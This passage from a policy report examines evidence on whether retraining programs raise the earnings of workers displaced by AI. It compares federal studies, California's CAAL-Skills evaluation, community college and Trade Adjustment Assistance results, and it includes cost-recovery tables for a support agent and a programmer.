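The study also covers only nine months of earnings, and the gains could fade afterward or grow as people settle into a new field. A programmer who starts again at a junior salary, for example, might not show a gain for several years. The study also starts counting earnings when people leave their program, and trainees from exposed jobs stayed enrolled almost six months longer than their partners. Any wages the partners earned during that time are left out.

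The most important limit of these findings for a well-paid programmer is that the trainees had averaged about $40,000 a year in 2010 dollars, or around $60,000 now. A programmer who made $180,000 earned three times as much and, as with the sector programs, has less to gain from changing occupation. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, also cautioned in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025), "I don't think we can generalize across the board." She noted that the people in the sample could have lost their jobs for any reason.

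### A less favorable reading of the federal records

Jacobs and Canedy (2026) used the same federal reporting system in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They scored people's progress on an index from −1 to 1, based half on the change in their wages and half on whether their new work is less routine.

Among trainees, 61 percent improved, compared with 58 percent of other participants. But trainees entered the program with about half the 2023 earnings of the others, so they had more room to recover. When the researchers matched 64,527 trainees with similar people who had not trained, the trainees did very slightly worse, scoring 0.009 lower.

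Jacobs and Canedy's result is a reason to be cautious about the larger estimates of trainees' pay gains, because a substantial rise in pay should have pushed the scores up at least a little. It does not directly contradict the finding that trainees earned more, since someone who got a raise in a more routine job could score zero on the index. The index also measures exposure to older kinds of automation, and Jacobs and Canedy warn that their matched groups still differed in several ways.

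In 1,483 matched pairs, apprentices scored 0.038 higher than similar people who had not been apprentices. Before matching, 71 percent of apprentices and of people in customized training had improved, compared with 59 percent of people in ordinary occupational courses. Working with employers probably helps, as the sector trials also suggest, but employers choose their apprentices and are likely to pick promising ones.

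### Setting the gain against the cost

A gain in pay has to cover both tuition and the wages a person gives up while studying. Suppose a support agent who earned $40,000 a year takes a six-month course that costs $7,500, the usual cap on a voucher in Long Beach. Without the course, she could have gone straight into another support job at her old pay, so she gives up $20,000 in wages, which brings the total cost to $27,500.

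If she gains 13.4 percent, like the trainees from exposed jobs in the 2025 study, she will earn an extra $1,340 a quarter. The table shows how long that gain would take to cover the cost under different assumptions.

| Case | Cost | Gain per quarter | Time to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | $27,500 | $1,340 | 5.1 years |
| She would have been out of work for those six months anyway | $7,500 | $1,340 | 1.4 years |
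| The course costs $2,500 | $22,500 | $1,340 | 4.2 years |
| She aims for a highly exposed occupation and gains 9 percent | $27,500 | $900 | 7.6 years |

The $2,500 course costs about the national average, based on Jacobs and Canedy's figures of $500 million a year for around 200,000 vouchers. Cheaper tuition helps, but the time out of work matters much more. Training is therefore a better investment for someone who is unlikely to find another job soon.

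The agent would recover her own losses faster than the table suggests, because the local board would pay the tuition and she could collect roughly $10,000 in unemployment benefits during the course. She would then be $10,000 worse off than if she had taken the support job, and the gain would cover that in just under two years. But if the gain shrank steadily to nothing over ten years, it would add up to $26,800, slightly less than the full cost of $27,500.

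For a programmer who could return to a $180,000 job, six months of study would cost $90,000 in lost pay. With the same tuition, he would need about four years to recover the cost if he also gained 13.4 percent, or 18 years if he gained the same $1,340 a quarter as the support agent. Neither figure is a forecast, because the study offers too little evidence about people with his pay.

### California's own programs

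California has unusually good data for these comparisons because a state partnership links training records from several agencies with ten years of earnings. *CAAL-Skills* (Rothstein, Santillano and colleagues, 2022) used the data to evaluate ten training programs, studying people who entered them between mid-2014 and mid-2016. The California Workforce Development Board funded the evaluation.

For most programs, the comparison group came from people who had received job-search help without training. The researchers weighted this group to resemble the trainees in age, sex, race, industry and four years of earnings, and compared people only within the same local labor market. They measured employment and earnings one and a half to three years after entry, when most trainees had finished. The averages include people without jobs, unlike the main results in the national study of exposed workers.

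| Program | Change in employment | Change in quarterly earnings | Researchers' rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIOA training for dislocated workers | +11.6 percentage points | +20.2% | Credible |
| WIOA training for adults | +9.6 points | +29.8% | Credible |
| State-certified apprenticeship | +6.2 points | +32.7% | Credible |
| Community college career courses, ages 25 to 49 | +2.7 points | No clear change | Credible |
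| Employment Training Panel | +1.6 points | +6.0% | Suggestive |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | +8.8 points | No clear change | Credible |

The large gain for dislocated workers is the result most relevant to laid-off office staff. A 20 percent gain would be worth $2,000 a quarter to someone who would otherwise average $10,000. Part of the gain comes from more people having jobs. In the adult program, for example, employment rose from about 62 to 72 percent, which would account for roughly half the increase in average earnings if the extra workers earned typical pay.

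The data did not include education, so a programmer with a degree might have been compared with someone who had earned the same salary without one. Four years of similar pay makes this less of a problem while both stay in their old field, but the degree could matter a lot once they have to leave it. The study also does not report results by former occupation, so the average could hide large gains for support agents and none for programmers.

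The California Policy Lab's *New Research Finds Positive Long-Run Effects for State Training Programs* (2022) summarized the study as finding causal evidence for eight programs, five of which raised earnings. But the full report describes the evidence for two of those five, youth training and the Employment Training Panel, as only suggestive.

### Community college courses

Community colleges are the cheapest way to train large numbers of people, but students in their career courses earned an average of only $37 a quarter more than the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That result comes from a study by Rothstein and colleagues of about 277,000 students aged 25 to 49.

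The study counted anyone who had enrolled in at least one career course. PPIC, a public policy institute, followed nearly one million career education students at California's community colleges and found that the vast majority never earned a credential. Adults who reached advanced courses did better in the Rothstein study, earning $600 (5 percent) more a quarter than similar people. But reaching those courses takes some persistence, which employers would probably reward anyway.

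These students are also a poor guide to what college does for displaced workers, because most had steady or rising earnings when they enrolled. The researchers therefore compared them with people who had sought job-search help a year or two earlier and had since recovered. A marketer who enrolls after losing her job gives up less pay by studying than someone with a job, but she may need the course to lead to work much sooner.

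Most of the training behind the 20 percent gain for dislocated workers must have happened outside community college career courses. Although 26 percent of people in the dislocated worker program received some training, only 2.2 percent enrolled in one of those courses while still in the program. The gain therefore does not show that college courses work for dislocated workers, and a local board that moved its trainees into colleges to save money could not assume that they would gain as much.

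### The Employment Training Panel

Evaluating training for people who already have jobs requires a different comparison. Rothstein and colleagues compared panel trainees who had worked for at least five quarters in a row with people who had used job-search services two years earlier but had since been employed for just as long. The main comparison included 81,378 trainees.

Trainees earned $1,005 (6 percent) more a quarter than similar workers and were slightly more likely to have a job. The earnings gain was about $1,200 for men and $620 for women. A 2003 evaluation that the researchers cite also found benefits.

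The researchers doubted their result because the trainees' earnings stayed fairly steady after the course began, while the comparison group's earnings started to fall exactly when the comparison started. Nothing had happened to the comparison group then, so the fall suggests a flaw in how the researchers constructed the group. The data also lacked the trainees' ages.

Another problem is that employers tend to train the people they plan to keep, and a company that takes on a state training contract may be in better shape than its competitors. So a salesperson whose firm trains him on new software could be less likely than average to lose his job even if the training is useless. The panel may well help people keep up with changes in their jobs, but this study can't show that it would save the jobs of staff whose employer wants fewer of them.

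### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Workers displaced by foreign trade could get longer training and more income support than WIOA offers, so their program is a useful comparison for retraining people displaced by AI. Studies of how well it worked have had conflicting results.

Rothstein and colleagues found that trainees in California were 8.8 percentage points more likely to be employed than similar job seekers, but did not earn more on average. Some may have found low-paid work. The estimate is based on few people because only 1,272 Californians entered the program in the two years studied, and 58 percent of them trained. The participants were also older, at 49 on average. Three years may be too short to judge a program whose courses could be long.

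*Can Displaced Labor be Retrained?* followed 300,000 workers nationwide for ten years and found much larger benefits. Some federal investigators approved more of the workers' petitions than others did, and which investigator handled a petition was largely a matter of chance. The study could therefore compare similar workers who did and did not get access. This is closer to a lottery than matching is, because workers' determination did not affect which investigator they got.

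Workers with approved petitions earned about $50,000 more over the ten years, both because more of them worked and because their pay was higher, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. The study attributes the lasting part of the benefit to training rather than to the extra unemployment payments. In the worst-hit regions, approved workers were more likely to change industries and move to places with better prospects.

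Both findings could be true, because the California study followed a few hundred trainees for three years, while the national one followed everyone covered by a petition for ten years. A temporary gain can still be worthwhile, and $50,000 would cover the cost of most courses in this report. But the gain came from a whole package of support, so it is weak evidence that a $7,500 voucher alone would help.

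Wage insurance, one part of that package, might suit a former programmer better than a course. It pays displaced workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference in pay. Jacobs and Canedy cite recent evidence that it may have helped people return to work sooner and earn more in the long run.

### Why these studies look better than the national trial

The national trial found no significant gain from access to training money, while the California study found a 20 percent gain for dislocated workers who trained. Selection is one likely reason for the difference. Trainees had to apply, choose a course and persuade a caseworker, but the comparison groups include people with little interest in a new career, because some people on unemployment benefits have to enroll in job-search services.

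Hyman and colleagues argue that caseworkers' decisions make the comparison more credible by adding some chance to who trains. They may be partly right, but people who pass a caseworker's checks probably have better prospects of finishing a course and finding work than others of the same age and past pay. Requiring applicants to show a need for training tends to have the opposite effect, since it favors people with weaker job prospects.

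The California results suggest that trainees may have differed from the comparison group before training in ways that affected their earnings. Trainees' earnings should lag at first, as they did in the national trial, but those in the adult program began to earn more than the comparison group immediately after entering. On-the-job training could explain some of this, but trainees can't have learned much from a course they had just started. The state's wage records also leave out people who move away or work for themselves, so the trainees' advantage would look larger than it was if they were more committed to finding a local job.

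The trial also measured the effect of access to training money rather than training itself. That access raised the share of dislocated workers who trained by only 11 percentage points. If training raised trainees' earnings by 20 percent, or roughly $1,100 a quarter, the average for the whole group would have risen by about $120 a quarter. The trial could not have distinguished that increase from chance, so it does not rule out the California result.

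Both groups in that part of the trial could get the same help from staff. In the comparison studies, trainees often received counseling and assessments along with their course, while the comparison group mostly had lighter help. In the national trial, staff help alone raised earnings by about 7 percent. If the California trainees benefited as much from it, the course would account for about 13 percentage points of their 20 percent gain, before any allowance for selection.

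Finally, the trial took place in a weak labor market, while California's trainees finished their courses in a stronger one. The largest gains for people from exposed jobs came in 2022–24, when employers were short of staff. Hyman and colleagues concluded in 2025 that training works better in a tight market, although they cite a review of more than 200 evaluations that suggests the opposite. If Hyman and colleagues are right, some of the gap between the trial's results and those of the later studies reflects a real difference in how well training worked, and today's trainees should look at hiring in the field they want to enter before relying on either result.

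The California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* project plans to measure how well the state's programs prepare people for AI-intensive jobs, using trainees' employment and earnings before and after training. It has not published results yet.
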